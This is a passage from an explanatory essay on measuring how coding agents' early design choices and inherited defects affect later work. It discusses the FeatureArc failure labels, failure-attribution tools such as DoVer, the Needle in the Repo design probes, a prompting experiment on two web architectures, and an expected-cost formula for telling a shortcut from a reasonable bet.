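| at least 50% | A or B, whichever it tests first |
| at least 43% | A |
| at least 35% | A and B together |

At the 50% threshold, either shortcut alone is enough to cause a failure, and the search stops at the first one it finds. Zeller recommends undoing that change and searching again. Delta debugging is therefore better at narrowing a long list of suspected changes to a few than at dividing the loss among them. Researchers can then test every combination of those that remain.

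### Reading the run instead of repeating it

Reading the record of a finished run takes far fewer resources than running the agent again. In *FeatureArc*, ten agents extended 73 features from 53 repositories, each over two to ten stages. Each agent worked in one continuous session, and nobody told it when a stage had failed.

Three language models then read the records independently. When diagnosing a failed stage, they could also see the hidden tests, the test logs and the developers' patches. They judged whether an earlier defect had caused all, part or none of the failure, and at which stage that defect had first appeared. The majority decided the label, and the first author settled any three-way disagreement.

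By these labels, 72.9% of failed later stages involved an inherited defect. It was the whole cause in 47.1% and part of the cause in 25.9%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. To check the models' labels, the first author labelled a sample without seeing them and agreed with them on inheritance in all 90 cases compared.

That agreement is good evidence that a defect was present and that careful readers can trace it to an earlier stage. It does not establish that the later stage would have passed without the defect, because the human and the models judged the same record. Cleve and Zeller write that analysis can rule out a cause in debugging, but "only testing can show its presence." Testing here would mean repairing the inherited defect and running the later stage again, which the study did not do.

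Its closest substitute compares different agents on the same stage of the same task. Agents that had passed the previous stage passed the new tests 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for agents that had failed it. This removes differences between tasks, but the agents that failed earlier may be weaker overall.

Inheritance labels can overstate the effect of early code. In the partly inherited failures, the new mistake alone might have been enough to fail the stage. Even after a repair, a fresh run can go wrong somewhere else.

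Readers' labels can also understate how much early code contributes to later failures, because code debt doesn't always leave a defect. Suppose the agent's early code repeats the same logic in seven places, and a later request requires changing all of them. If the agent changes six and misses one, a reader will probably label the failure as new. Yet the agent might have succeeded if the logic had been in one shared function. The only way to find out is to run the later request again, starting from code reorganised that way.

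Research on agent failures often looks for the "decisive error", the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *TrajAudit* (2026), for example, has a model search a coding agent's record for the earliest such error. But the record covers only the run that failed, so it doesn't show whether correcting that step would have led to success.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested judgements about which step caused a failure in systems of several cooperating agents. They re-examined 29 human-labelled failures and found the label uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. Their tool edits the suspected step and continues the run from there. Depending on the tasks, this confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected errors and left the rest undecided. Sometimes any one of several edits could rescue the same run, so it had no single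 decisive error.

A study could combine the two methods by labelling every failure and then repairing and rerunning a random sample. The sample should include failures labelled as new, since any unnoticed code debt would be there.

### Tasks built around one design property

Another approach is to design the task so that it tests only one choice. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ programs, called probes, each designed to test one of nine design properties. In one probe, the program already has code for checking search filters, and the request adds a new way to type a filter. A solution can send the new input through the existing code or build a second parser beside it. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a separate script looks for signs of a second parser.

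Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations, some working as agents and others answering directly. Of the 483 results, 36.2% passed both the behaviour tests and the structural check, and 13.3% passed only the behaviour tests. The hardest property was dependency control, which means avoiding unnecessary links between modules; 2 of 46 attempts (4.3%) passed. Each configuration was run once on each probe, and some properties have only two probes, so the ranking of properties is rough.

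The probes identify a choice but do not measure how much work it adds later. Configurations passed only 20.6% of the multi-step probes, compared with 53.5% of the single-step ones, but these are different tasks, and nobody gave an agent the same later step from both a good and a bad early design. The 64 results that passed only the behaviour tests would be useful starting codebases for that experiment. Researchers could pair each with a solution to the same probe that passed both checks, where one exists, and give an agent the same further request starting from each codebase.

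The effect of an early choice can also depend on the instructions for the later work. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make sixty successive changes to one part of a web application. The experiment used two architectures: in the Spring version, a new rule is usually a statement added to an existing method, while in the OfficeFloor version it is a new function connected to a pipeline.

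The agent worked under five conditions, with ten runs of each architecture per condition. With a plain request, 34% of all changes in the Spring version were to the single most-changed file. When the prompt included a formula for structural cost, this fell to 12%. In the OfficeFloor version, the share was already 11% with a plain request, and other instructions barely changed it. It rose to 15% when a second agent reviewed each change and the first agent acted on the review. A prompt for cleaner structure could therefore appear to have a large effect or almost none, depending on the architecture chosen earlier. Likewise, a partial swap measures the effect of a choice under one set of instructions, and the result may differ under another.

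The Spring version, whose code was more concentrated, was also cheaper to change. Over the last twelve requests, a change to it cost $0.15 (about 8%) less on average and took 48 seconds less. Anyone who had called the concentrated design a shortcut because of its shape would have predicted the wrong result. The finding also goes against the commercial interest of Sagenschneider, who works for OfficeFloor. However, there was only one codebase per architecture, and concentration might become expensive after more than sixty changes.

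### A shortcut, an error or a reasonable bet

Whether a choice looks like a shortcut often depends on what people ask for next. In one of Zhu and colleagues' probes, the agent extends an `add` function to four types of number over three steps. In most configurations, the agent wrote a separate one-line definition for each type. This fails the structural check because every further type needs another definition, whereas one generic definition would cover them all. But the separate definitions add almost no work if no further type is requested, and they may even be more convenient if the next request is to detect overflow in integers only.

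A swap that uses only the request that came next measures the cost in one possible future. A fairer measure of the choice averages over several requests that were plausible when the agent made it:

expected extra cost = Σ pₖ × (extra effort if the next request is k)

Here pₖ is the weight given to request k. Suppose the agent hard-codes Python in the first step of the code search program. Researchers then run three possible next requests from this version and from one with a language interface. The numbers are invented:

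| Next request | Weight | Extra tokens from the hard-coded version |
|---|---|---|
| Add JavaScript and C++ | 30% | +600,000 |
| Print the results as JSON | 40% | 0 |
| Skip files on an ignore list | 30% | −50,000 |

The third figure is negative because the hard-coded program is shorter, so the agent has less to read. Hard-coding is expected to add 0.3 × 600,000 − 0.3 × 50,000 = 165,000 tokens to the later work. If building the interface in the first step would have taken 100,000 extra tokens, hard-coding saved fewer tokens than it was likely to add. At that figure, hard-coding would be expected to save tokens overall if the weight on new languages fell below about 20% and the weights on the other two requests kept the same ratio to each other.

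The weights are a matter of judgement. To set them, researchers could ask several programmers who have read only the first specification to each write the next request they expect, or they could collect requests from similar projects. The result should hold for more than one set of weights. Here the first specification includes a hint of more languages to come, so a low weight on requests for them would be hard to defend.

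Identifying an error requires no such forecast, because the code already fails to do something it was supposed to do. Code that meets its current requirements is a shortcut if the extra work it was expected to cause later is greater than the work it saved, given what the agent could have known. If the expected extra work is smaller, the choice was a reasonable bet, even if the next request happens to require much more work because of it. A swap using the new-languages request would measure the same 600,000 extra tokens whether the choice was a shortcut or a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

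The distinction matters when researchers use the amount of later work to judge or train an agent. If a benchmark's later requests nearly always generalise the earlier ones, general designs will look better than they would in projects where users often never request the expected extensions. An agent trained on such a benchmark could learn to build an interface for every language when users have asked for only one language.
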